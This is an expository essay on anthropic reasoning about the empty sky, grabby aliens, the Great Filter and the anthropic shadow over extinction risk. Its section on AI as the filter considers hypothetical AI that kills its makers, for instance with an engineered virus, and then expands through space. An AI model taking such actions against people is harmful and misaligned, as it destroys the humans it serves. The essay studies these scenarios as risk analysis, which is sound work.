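The figures for settlement also raise a selection problem. Suppose settlers who reached Earth a hundred million years ago would have prevented humans from evolving. Every species like ours will then find that no settlers reached its planet early enough to prevent it from evolving. Under SSA, with such species as the reference class, this observation has a likelihood of one however common settlers are. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes how an almost full universe could look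 empty to us for this reason. It adds that such a universe would conflict with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

Someone who uses SSA can still learn from the rest of the sky and from when our species appeared, since species like ours mostly appear early where settlers are common, before the settlers reach them. But the jump to 99.6 and 85 per cent depends on treating the emptiness of our own neighbourhood as ordinary evidence. That is correct under SIA or FNC, because settlers reduce the number of species like ours.

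### The same uncertainty under SIA

Sandberg and colleagues draw no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Under SIA, our existence is evidence that civilisations are more common, and only the empty sky keeps the estimate of their number from rising further.

Let f be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able and willing to spread between galaxies. Suppose that probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. On a plausible history of planet formation, civilisations could have reached us by now from about K = 1.7 × 10^16 such planets. The chance that none did is (1 − f)^K, or approximately e^(−Kf). If the share of civilisations that expand is fixed, a tenfold increase in f means ten times as many people in our position, so SIA multiplies this by f:

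f × e^(−Kf)

The table compares the weight of each value of f with and without SIA, relative to the highest weight in its column. Both columns include the emptiness of our neighbourhood as ordinary evidence.

| f | Silence alone | Silence and SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 0.00000003 | 0.000001 |
| 10^-16 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 10^-17 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 10^-18 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 10^-20 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 10^-30 | 1 | 0.00000000000005 |

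The empty sky rules out high rates of civilisations per planet but is equally consistent with all low rates, so SIA is needed to exclude those. With both, and a log-uniform prior, the median rate is about 4 × 10^-17, or one planet in 25 million billion, and 90 per cent of the probability lies within a factor of sixty. At the median rate, the expected number of civilisations that began early enough and close enough to reach us is 0.7. SIA therefore raises the estimate almost to the rate at which one would probably have reached us already.

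The prior only has to give some weight to this range. Even someone whose best guess is that life begins on one planet in 10^100, with the same standard deviation of fifty powers of ten, ends up with almost the same median.

If civilisations are this common, they will eventually occupy most of the space that humans could reach. In a simulation based on these assumptions, Earth's descendants get an average of 5 per cent of the reachable universe, and others reach the other 95 per cent first. If humans never left home, others would eventually take about 64 per cent of our share, and the rest would stay empty. The 64 per cent figure ranges from about 50 to 80 per cent under different assumptions about when habitable planets form or how long civilisations take to evolve.

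If probes can keep restoring their speed, how fast they travel hardly affects the number of civilisations we should expect to be within our descendants' reach. Doubling the speed would multiply the volume from which others could have reached us by eight, so silence would imply that they were eight times rarer. But our descendants could also reach eight times the volume.

The calculation assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. Without that assumption, SIA would strongly favour a universe where hardly any do, because such a universe can contain far more people like us even though its sky looks just as empty.

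### How visible an expansion would be

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, used SIA to ask whether we should expect to see an expanding civilisation before it reaches us. His answer depends only on v, the civilisation's expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

For a given rate of new civilisations, let X be the number we would expect to have reached us by now. The chance that none has reached us is e^(−X). SIA multiplies this by X, which cancels the 1/X of a log-uniform prior, so the posterior density for X is e^(−X).

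Light outruns the settlers. At any moment in the past, the region from which light could have reached us by now had 1/v³ times the volume of the region from which settlers could have. The expected number of civilisations that we could see but that have not arrived is therefore X(1/v³ − 1). Averaging the chance of seeing none over every value of X gives:

∫ e^(−X(1/v³ − 1)) × e^(−X) dX = ∫ e^(−X/v³) dX = v³

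The chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³.

| Speed, v | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 124 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.03 |

The figures for fast expansion are low because of a selection effect. At v = 0.9, settlers would already have arrived from 73 per cent of the region whose light has reached us, and nobody like us would be here. The warning time is also short. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, settlers who set out from a billion light-years away at that speed would arrive only about 110 million years after the light from their departure. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years. An empty sky is therefore good evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion, but much weaker evidence against fast expansion.

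Searches have not yet covered most of the distances involved. Olson calculates that even if a complete survey found nothing, someone using SIA should still expect life to fill most of the universe eventually. With his figures and v = 0.8, life would never reach only about 1 per cent of it.

He finds this certainty suspicious. The result barely depends on the history of planet formation or the spread of the prior, which suggests to him that SIA is a very strong assumption. He calls it the weakest link in his argument. His earlier calculations, which used SSA, predicted this many visible civilisations only if humans had arrived one to two standard deviations later than the average species at our stage.

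Expanding civilisations might instead be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that automated industry could spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, and recommends looking for artefacts and faint traces. If so, we can learn very little from the galaxy survey about how many such civilisations exist. The fact that none has displaced us would still limit their number, as long as quiet settlers would also have prevented humans from evolving.

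### A narrow range between empty and full

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) considers anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us, such as self-copying probes. He reduces the problem to the launch rate, the speed of travel and the date when launches could begin. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the spread occurred at a tenth of the speed of light, a rate of about one launch per million galaxies would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. Over 99.9 per cent of it would be filled if even one star in about 10^16 had ever produced a launch.

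In such a model, the filled share of the universe is close to 1 − e^(−X), with X as defined above. This share rises from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent as X goes from 0.01 to 6.9, which is less than a 700-fold increase. If your prior is spread evenly over fifty powers of ten, only about 6 per cent of it falls in this range. The universe should then be almost empty or almost full, because a partly filled one would require a rate within this range. But under SIA, about 99 per cent of the posterior falls there.

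No observation of the sky has yet shown that civilisations fill part of the universe. An SIA user believes they do because there would be fewer people like us if civilisations arose less often, and no room left for people like us if they arose more often.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, also conclude that the universe is partly filled, but start from the date at which humans appeared. If intelligence requires several hard steps, most civilisations should appear in the distant future, because red dwarfs live so long. With six hard steps, humans would be among the earliest 11 per cent of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the earliest 1 per cent if planets can stay habitable for trillions of years.

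They explain the date we appeared by appealing to what they call grabby civilisations. A grabby civilisation expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents others like us from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, species like ours can appear only before then, so our date is no longer surprising.

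The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | How they estimate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time | From the number of hard steps in Earth's history | A power of 3 to 12, with 6 as the middle estimate |
| How often grabby civilisations begin | By treating today's date as a random draw from their starting dates | Roughly one per million galaxies |
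| How fast they expand | From the fact that we see none | More than half the speed of light |

They estimate from these values that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another such civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also limits the number of quiet civilisations, those that never expand. If each lasts a million years and the power is six, there would have to be over 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we could expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, and over ten million for one to be active there now. Anyone who thinks that humanity has a fair chance of expanding should therefore expect searches for other civilisations in our galaxy to fail. Hanson and colleagues note that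 SIA favours higher ratios of quiet to grabby civilisations in proportion to their size, which would allow for more quiet neighbours.

*Hail S. Jay Olson* acknowledges that Olson had already estimated the speed and frequency of expanding civilisations in nearly the same way. The two models share their main assumptions, so their agreement does not independently confirm that such civilisations exist.

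### Does our early date need explaining?

The argument from human earliness fails if long-lived planets around small stars are uninhabitable, or if there were few hard steps. Hanson and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that stellar flares, or having one side of a planet always face its star, would rule out intelligence only if intelligence must follow a path like ours. Life in a deep ocean might not be affected. Kipping avoids the hard-steps model because Mills and colleagues have challenged it. If oxygen set the schedule on Earth, the chance of intelligence need not rise steeply with time, and our date may be fairly ordinary.

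The Sun's age also counts against a high power. If planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and the power is above four, fewer than about 10 per cent of the stars that have produced civilisations by now should be as young as the Sun. Hanson and colleagues take this as evidence that the power is lower, or that life began around an older star and travelled here.

Our date is surprising only if we compare ourselves with observers in the distant future, as SSA allows. Under SIA, later observers make no difference, because they are not in our situation. The inference from our date to grabby aliens has the same form as the doomsday argument, since it favours a theory under which most later observers never exist. Anyone who rejects the doomsday argument because of this step should also reject the inference to grabby aliens.

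Even under SSA, the inference works only with a particular reference class. Hanson and colleagues count only civilisations that begin outside anyone else's territory. But a civilisation that holds a million galaxies could contain a huge number of observers. If they belong in the class, nearly everyone in it lives inside such a territory. The model then explains why we appeared so early, but makes it very surprising that we live outside one.

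A simpler weakness of the speed estimate is that it assumes grabby civilisations exist. If there are none, the sky is certain to look empty. Someone who is unsure whether they exist should treat the empty sky partly as evidence that any such civilisations are fast and partly as evidence that there are none.

### Rare per planet, per galaxy or per universe

Most of these results imply that intelligence is rare per planet, provided that some civilisations expand. In the table of weights, values of f above 10^-15 get almost no weight, with or without SIA. An SSA user who sets aside the absence of aliens on Earth reaches a similar limit from the date at which we appeared, because in a universe with many more expanding civilisations, nearly all species like ours would have appeared earlier. If f is below 10^-15 and at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands between galaxies, intelligence arises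 on fewer than one Earth-like planet in 100 billion.

Intelligent life is then probably rare per galaxy too. If the Milky Way has ten billion Earth-like planets, it would produce fewer than 0.1 civilisations in its whole history at that rate, so we are probably alone in it. This conclusion depends on the data and the assumption about expansion, and little on the choice between SIA and SSA.

Estimates for the observable universe depend heavily on whether we apply SIA. Under SIA, with v = 0.8, Olson's average rate implies that roughly 600 expanding civilisations begin there every billion years, before allowing for space that others already occupy. Without SIA, the empty sky sets no lower limit on the rate. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of the probability that we are alone, which range from 39 to 85 per cent, then depend mainly on how widely they spread their prior for the origin of life.

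If interstellar expansion is impossible, or if almost nobody attempts it, the absence of visitors is not evidence of how often intelligence arises. Radio searches have covered too few stars to provide that evidence instead. Under SSA, our estimate of the rate per planet would depend on biology, the dates in Earth's history and the prior, and the rate could still be extremely low. Under SIA, we would conclude that intelligence is common on planets like ours, and that the galaxy contains many civilisations too far away or too short-lived for us to have noticed.

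## Whether the empty sky says anything about catastrophe from AI

For someone who accepts SIA, an empty sky is bad news about the future. It suggests that pq is tiny, where p is the fraction of planets that produce intelligence and q is the fraction of civilisations that go on to expand visibly. SIA favours a high p, so q must be tiny, which means that almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to expand visibly.

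Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, illustrated this with three possible worlds of three planets each. In every world, one planet eventually colonises the galaxy and something stops the other two. In two of the worlds, the obstacle comes before our stage, so only one planet has people like us. In the third, it comes later, so all three planets have people like us. If the worlds start out equally likely, their weights under SIA are 1, 1 and 3, so the probability that the obstacle is still ahead rises from 33 to 60 per cent. With realistic numbers of planets, the shift is far larger.

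### Two filters of the same size

A Great Filter is early if its main obstacle comes before humanity's current stage, and late if it comes after. Suppose that with an early filter, one planet in a million reaches our stage and every civilisation that reaches it expands. With a late filter, one planet in 10 reaches our stage and one in 100,000 of those civilisations expands. Either way, one planet in a million produces an expanding civilisation, so the sky would look the same and you couldn't use it to tell whether the filter is early or late. (The real filter must be much stricter.) Suppose also that you are 99 per cent confident, based on biology, that the filter is early.

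SIA multiplies each hypothesis by the share of planets with people at our stage:

early : late = 99 × 10^-6 : 1 × 10^-1 = 99 : 100,000, or about 1 : 1,000

You began 99 per cent sure that humanity would expand, and you now give it a chance of about 0.1 per cent.

Under SSA, if the reference class includes only beings at our stage, finding yourself at that stage is not evidence for either hypothesis, because every member of the class is at that stage under both.

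The result is very different if the class also includes the descendants of civilisations that expand. Suppose each civilisation that expands eventually has a billion times as many people as one at our stage. If the filter is early, about one person in a billion lives at our stage. If it is late, there are 100,000 civilisations like ours for every one that expands, so about one person in 10,000 lives at our stage. Being at our stage is therefore 100,000 times as probable if the filter is late.

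| Rule | Factor in favour of a late filter | Odds, starting from 99 to 1 for an early one |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with only beings at our stage in the class | 1 | 99 to 1 for early |
| SSA, with descendants in the class as well | about 100,000 | about 1,000 to 1 for late |
| SIA | 100,000 | about 1,000 to 1 for late |

The middle row is the doomsday argument again, with an early birth rank as the evidence. SIA normally cancels that argument, but not here, because the total number of people is nearly the same under both hypotheses and slightly higher if the filter is late. Grace points out in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that SIA makes the doomsday argument stronger in this case.

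Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applied SIA, SSA and FNC to the same model. She found that SIA and FNC always raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of SSA depends on the details. In her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she concludes that anyone who thinks one of these rules is probably correct should expect a larger filter ahead, even without deciding which rule it is.

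That overstates the agreement, because SSA favours a larger future filter only if the reference class extends beyond our own stage. The class can extend forwards, as in the table, or back to animals. Including animals favours a late filter if the rival obstacle lies between animals and people, but makes no difference if the rival obstacle is the origin of life, because planets without life have no animals either. Extending the class forwards has the problem illustrated by Bostrom's Adam, where the same choice of class leads Adam to expect a deer to appear.

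Hanson, who had favoured SIA's kind of reasoning since 1998, wrote in *Beware future filters* that Grace's result had made him drastically increase his estimate of existential risk. He also calculated that humanity would be in danger even if only a small part of the filter remained. If the whole filter stops all but one in 10^20 potential civilisations, it covers twenty factors of ten. If a tenth of it, or two factors of ten, still lies ahead, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of expanding.

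But Hanson adds that low odds of expansion need not mean extinction. Our descendants might survive but always stop would-be colonists from leaving. Starships might also be impractical, for example if an industrial economy that can repair itself is too large to carry. SIA raises the probability of these outcomes as well as disaster.

### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys nearly all civilisations soon after they develop it. He expects AI to advance much faster than space settlement, so a civilisation faces superintelligence while it still lives on one planet and a single disaster can end it. He describes two such disasters. Rival groups might hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict might then escalate into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or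 a superintelligent AI might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus.

Garrett estimates that a civilisation would then be detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation with optimistic values for the other factors. The astronomical ones multiply to about 0.1, and the ones for life, intelligence and technology also multiply to about 0.1. One civilisation therefore appears in the galaxy every hundred years, which leaves one or two in existence at any time:

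N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L, or 1 to 2 when L is 100 to 200 years

This would explain why radio searches have found nothing. But at that rate, some 50 million civilisations have arisen in the galaxy over the past five billion years. If one in a million of them had left behind machines that spread between the stars, there would have been about fifty such expansions. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the absence of any galaxy-wide civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but it is also evidence that superintelligences that outlive their makers are rare. He says biologists favour much lower values for life and intelligence. With those values, there would be few civilisations to begin with, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

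Grace and Hanson both saw the difficulty in 2010. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", or AI whose goals are harmful to people) quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that kills its makers and then uses the resources of other stars would look to astronomers like any other expanding civilisation. It therefore counts towards q, the fraction of civilisations that expand, and a late filter requires q to be tiny.

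### Three kinds of AI disaster

The objection applies only to AI that expands. An AI could destroy its makers and never expand. It might break down without people to maintain it, or its goal, such as stimulating its own reward signal, might require nothing from other stars. A comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* makes this point. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* places the main obstacle before self-sufficient automated industry in space, rather than before superintelligence, so an AI could be deadly for a period while still unable to spread.

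In the remaining kind of disaster, people misuse AI to fight a war or make a pathogen, and no independent machine survives them. The nuclear war Garrett describes is an example. Such a disaster would leave nothing for astronomers to see, just like an AI that stops.

Either could be a late filter in principle, but it would have to happen almost everywhere, since 99,999 of every 100,000 civilisations in the example must fail to expand. Misuse would have to prevent expansion by civilisations with very different politics and biology, and an AI that stops would have to be the usual result even though different makers would give their machines different goals. Natural disasters are worse candidates because large asteroid impacts and nearby supernovae are far too rare to strike nearly every civilisation in the short time between its first computers and its first starships. *Two Types of Future Filters*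 nevertheless describes such events as the easiest kind of future filter to imagine.

Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes a nonviolent filter in which intelligent species invent contraception, their populations shrink, and machines take over more of the work. He suggests that the machines remain tools and stop working once their makers have died out. He also infers from the empty sky that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This doesn't follow, because a machine might be able to build probes without being conscious, and the sky would look just as empty if almost no planet had ever produced anyone to build machines.

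### How a late filter would redistribute the risk

The consequence for AI is easiest to see with numbers. Let the early filter be a little less tidy than before, so that 70 per cent of the civilisations that reach our stage expand. Suppose that, if the filter is early, direct evidence gives humanity these prospects:

- 50 per cent that people survive and expand
- 20 per cent that an AI destroys them and expands
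- 20 per cent that they die out and nothing expands
- 10 per cent that they survive and stay at home

If the filter is late, the first two outcomes together have a probability of only one in 100,000. If the other two keep their relative sizes, extinction without expansion rises to 67 per cent and staying at home to 33 per cent. Most people are unsure which filter they face, so their estimates will be a mixture:

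| Probability that the filter is late | Destroyed by an AI that expands | Extinct with no expansion | Extinct by either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The top row uses the 99 to 1 odds from biology, which SSA with a narrow reference class leaves unchanged. The bottom row uses the SIA result. Moving from the top row to the bottom almost eliminates the risk from an expanding AI but makes extinction more likely overall. The total risk from AI may not fall. If half of the extinctions without expansion result from misuse of AI or from an AI that stops, the total is 30 per cent with an early filter and 33 per cent with a late one.

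Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, finds that if the Great Filter and unfriendly AI cannot both threaten us, convincing evidence for both dangers might be better news than convincing evidence for only one. As an invented example, suppose each danger has a probability of 10 per cent, and your forecasting method is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. A perfect method warns of a danger only if it is real, while a worthless one has a 50 per cent chance of warning of each danger, whether or not it is real. After a single warning, the probability that you face one of the dangers is 43 per cent. After two warnings, you know the method is worthless, because the dangers cannot both be real, and the probability returns to 20 per cent. This result requires both warnings to come from the same doubtful method. If they came from separate methods whose reliability you knew,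 the second warning would normally make matters worse.

### AI that nobody could see coming

Some people argue that AI could still explain the silence if it spreads too fast for us to see it coming. A probe that crossed the galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about a hundred years after the light from its launch. But the galaxy is billions of years old, so if such launches were common, a probe should have reached Earth long ago. As with other fast settlers, our existence counts against frequent launches under SIA, and the fact that we appeared so late counts against them under SSA.

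*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers a more extreme version, in which AI travels faster than light and kills everything in the universe. The first civilisation to build such an AI would be the only one ever to exist, and it would see an empty sky until the AI was built. The essay acknowledges the obvious weakness that faster-than-light travel may be impossible.

### When an early filter is plausible anyway

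Without SIA, the empty sky makes little difference to the probability of a late filter, and in Sandberg and colleagues' model it strengthens the case for rare life and an early filter. Suppose you start with a 60 per cent probability that intelligence is rare, 30 per cent that it is common and spreads visibly, 5 per cent that it is common but destroys itself, and 5 per cent that it is common but keeps quiet. The empty sky rules out visible spread. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.7 raises self-destruction from 5 to about 7 per cent and rarity from 60 to about 86 per cent. Under SIA, rarity loses nearly all its probability, and self-destruction and quiet civilisations end up with about 50 per cent each.

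*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* starts from the opposite assumption. It argues that unless we are unique, something must stop a civilisation before it grows by another five to seven factors of ten. That might be self-destruction, but it can't be an AI that would consume resources without limit, so the essay concludes that we have little reason to worry about the usual AI scenario and plenty to worry about the Great Filter. This conclusion depends on our not being unique, and the neutrality claim leaves open the possibility that we are. If we are the first civilisation for a very long way in every direction, nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI anywhere we could see, and the empty sky gives us no reassurance about how ours will turn out.

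Mills and colleagues think the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, and they point to the arguments against that model. But their criticism is not reassuring about the future. If something like humans usually evolves once a planet is ready, one of the main candidates for an early filter is weaker. The filter could still be early if suitable planets are very rare, but otherwise more of it must lie ahead.

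Suppose that, of the 99 per cent you give to an early filter, 90 points rest on the difficulty of starting life. Proof that life had begun independently on Mars would remove nearly all of those points. That would leave odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an early filter and raise the probability of a late one to 10 per cent, as in the table's middle row. This inference does not need SIA.

### Simulated people

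Another objection accepts SIA and follows it further. If expanding civilisations create simulated people with experiences like ours, SIA counts those people too.

Let S be the number of such simulated people that each expanding civilisation creates, as a multiple of the population of one civilisation at our stage. With an early filter, there are 1 + S people in our situation for every expanding civilisation, counting in the same units. With a late filter, there are 100,000 + S. The factor in favour of a late filter is therefore:

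(100,000 + S) / (1 + S)

If S is zero, this is 100,000, as before. It falls to 2 when S is 100,000 and to 1.01 when S is ten million. If S is a trillion, the two hypotheses imply almost the same number of people in our situation, and the odds go back to 99 to 1 for an early filter. Since an expanding civilisation would control at least a galaxy's worth of energy, a trillion may be a low estimate.

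Doubts about whether simulated people could be conscious make little difference to an SIA user. If they give a 1 per cent probability to a universe where S is a trillion, and otherwise expect no simulations, SIA gives odds of about ten million to one for the universe with simulations. This is the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, but anyone who used SIA to establish the late filter has already accepted such reasoning and has no obvious reason for rejecting it here.

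A defender of the late filter has two replies. If we are not simulated, we should not count the simulated people, and the full factor of 100,000 applies again. If we are simulated, our simulation will probably end before we reach other stars. Simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take much more computing power than simulating one planet, so most simulations probably end before that stage.

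The first reply is correct but has a serious drawback. If S is a trillion and the starting odds are the same, an SIA user assigns a probability of only about one in a billion to not being simulated. They might still choose to act as if they were not simulated, because their decisions would matter far more in that case, but that choice would not make a late filter probable. In the second reply, our future is short because somebody switches the simulation off, which is unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

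### Estimates built from direct evidence

Direct evidence about AI risk includes how AI systems behave, how well developers can control them and how states are likely to use them. Like laboratory success in building AI, this evidence is free of the selection effect.

Progress towards settling space can also change the odds on the filter. Suppose you accept the 1,000 to 1 odds for a late filter, and humans or their machines then launch a successful wave of settlement. In the original example, this success was certain if the filter was early and had a one in 100,000 chance if it was late. The odds therefore return to the original 99 to 1 for an early filter. Evidence that engineers are close to building AI that could run its own industry in space should shift the odds the same way, but by less, provided that most civilisations stopped by a late filter fail before they get that far.

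How much the empty sky should change an estimate of AI risk depends on how much you trust SIA. Under SSA with a narrow reference class, the estimate should hardly change. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that SIA without simulations is the right approach, and otherwise keep the probability of a late filter at 1 per cent. The weighted average probability of a late filter is then about 11 per cent. The risk from an expanding AI falls from about 20 to 18 per cent, and the total risk of extinction rises from about 40 to 43 per cent. Few people could defend their original 20 per cent to within two points, so there is little reason to adjust it for the empty sky.

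Even someone fully convinced by the late-filter argument would have little reason to relax precautions against an expanding AI. If the filter is late, humanity has almost no chance of expanding, whatever it does about this danger. If the filter is early, the risk from such an AI is still 20 per cent, and a long future depends on avoiding it. The argument gives some reason to pay more attention to AI-assisted war and engineered pathogens, but what people know about weapons and disease already justifies that.

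## The record of survival

Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but any observers will find that life on their own planet has survived, whether or not catastrophes large enough to wipe it out are rare. If survival is therefore no evidence that such catastrophes are rare, then natural disasters could be much more likely than the past suggests, and humanity's record so far would not show that we are safe from new dangers such as AI.

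### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned this worry into a simple model. Suppose that in any million years a giant volcanic eruption has probability P, and that our ancestors survive such an eruption with probability Q. Someone alive at the end of the period should expect to find an eruption in its record with probability:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. To see why, picture 1,000 planets. Eruptions strike 500 of them and leave observers on only 50. The 500 quiet planets all keep their observers, so 550 planets have someone to study the record, and 50 of those records contain an eruption. A survivor who took 1/11 as the chance of an eruption in the next million years would be too low by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues call this factor the overconfidence parameter:

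η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

| Chance of surviving an eruption, Q | Overconfidence parameter when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 |

For an event that certainly kills everyone, Q is zero and the parameter is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about the probability of such events.

*Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a forum post, applies the idea to a chart of known disasters. The largest ones get smaller towards the present, which makes the danger seem to be fading, but survivors would see this pattern even if it were not. A reader of the post objects that planet-killing impacts probably have become rarer. Astronomers can also look for asteroids directly, and Ćirković and colleagues accept that such searches now matter more than counting craters. The supposed bias is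 therefore greatest for hazards known mainly from Earth's own record. Ćirković and colleagues' best example is supervolcanoes, one of which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago.

Ćirković and colleagues also apply the argument to particle physics. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies than colliders reach for about 4.5 billion years. One feared accident is vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could ever find vacuum decay in their own past, so the survival of the Earth and Moon is no reassurance.

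### A bound from the date Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that this selection effect could not distort. For some disasters, they could use other planets and stars. If black holes or exotic matter often destroyed planets, some of Earth's neighbours should have collapsed by now. Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence, because we would see it destroy a distant star only at the moment it reached us.

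For vacuum decay they used a date instead, much as Carter had done for intelligence. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay regularly sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before decay reached their region. Let τ be the average time before a region decays. The share of observers whose planet formed at time t is then proportional to:

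(rate of planet formation at t) × e^(−t/τ)

If the average time between such catastrophes is below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 per cent of observers would find that their planet formed as late as Earth did. If it is below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1 per cent would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9 per cent confidence. They also assumed that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, which puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

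The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that the formation date is evidence about the rate of catastrophes only if they also act before a planet forms. If a hazard, such as an asteroid impact, threatens a planet only once it exists, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. The objection is sound for most hazards but not for vacuum decay, which would stop planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

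Kent also thinks that, on cautious assumptions, natural collisions might carry only ten times the collider's risk, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion. He does not consider even a one-in-a-trillion risk reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

### Thomas's rebuttal

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such shadow. He starts with Bostrom's example of a fishing net. If the net has large holes, a catch of large fish is no evidence about small ones. But if you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, once you know that you live late in your planet's history, learning that no earlier disaster killed everyone gives you no further evidence. But living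 so late may itself be evidence that such disasters are rare.

To show that it is, Thomas moves by small steps from an ordinary case to ours. In the ordinary case, Jacob flips a coin many times and estimates its chance of landing heads from how often it does, and nobody disputes that he can do this.

Jacob now has a dog with a known chance of barking each time it sees heads, and it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence, because the chance of silence depends only on that count and the dog's chance of barking at each one.

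The next case replaces the coin with eruptions on Earth and the bark with a fatal eruption. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's record. She finds several eruptions, none of them fatal. Her position is like Jacob's, so she too should estimate the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency.

Finally, Jack lives on Earth and has the same record. Unlike Jill, he could not have found a fatal eruption in it. But the two can share everything they know about the history of both planets, including that they both exist. The only relevant thing Jack then knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Given that both exist, he was equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

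The mathematics is short. If there have been k eruptions in n periods, the probability of that record together with survival is:

[n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The factor for survival, Q^k, does not contain P, so the likelihood is highest when P equals the observed rate, k/n, just as it would be if every eruption were harmless. Ćirković and colleagues derive an equivalent formula when they extend their model to a series of disasters, so the observed rate is also the best fit in their model when the whole record is included.

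The factor of 5.5 comes from using only part of the evidence. Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, and Q is 0.1. Compare an eruption rate of 1/2 with one of 1/11:

| Evidence | Likelihood if P = 1/2 | Likelihood if P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival through all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
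| Both together | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Given survival, a record with so few eruptions favours the higher rate, as the shadow argument implies. But survival favours the lower rate much more strongly. Thomas compares ignoring the evidence from survival to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

The same correction tightens Tegmark and Bostrom's bound. Thomas finds that the 95 per cent limit on τ rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years if we also count the fact that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) likewise treats survival as evidence. It considers a universe with roughly a one in a billion chance of decaying each century. Nobody could ever rule out that decay rate completely, but observations made late enough would be strong statistical evidence against it.

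### How long humans have lasted

A similar dispute concerns the much shorter record of human survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 makes our record about a million times less likely than a negligible risk does, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 makes it ten times less likely. If we count the two million years of the genus *Homo* instead, a risk of 1 in 870,000 is enough to make the record ten times less likely.

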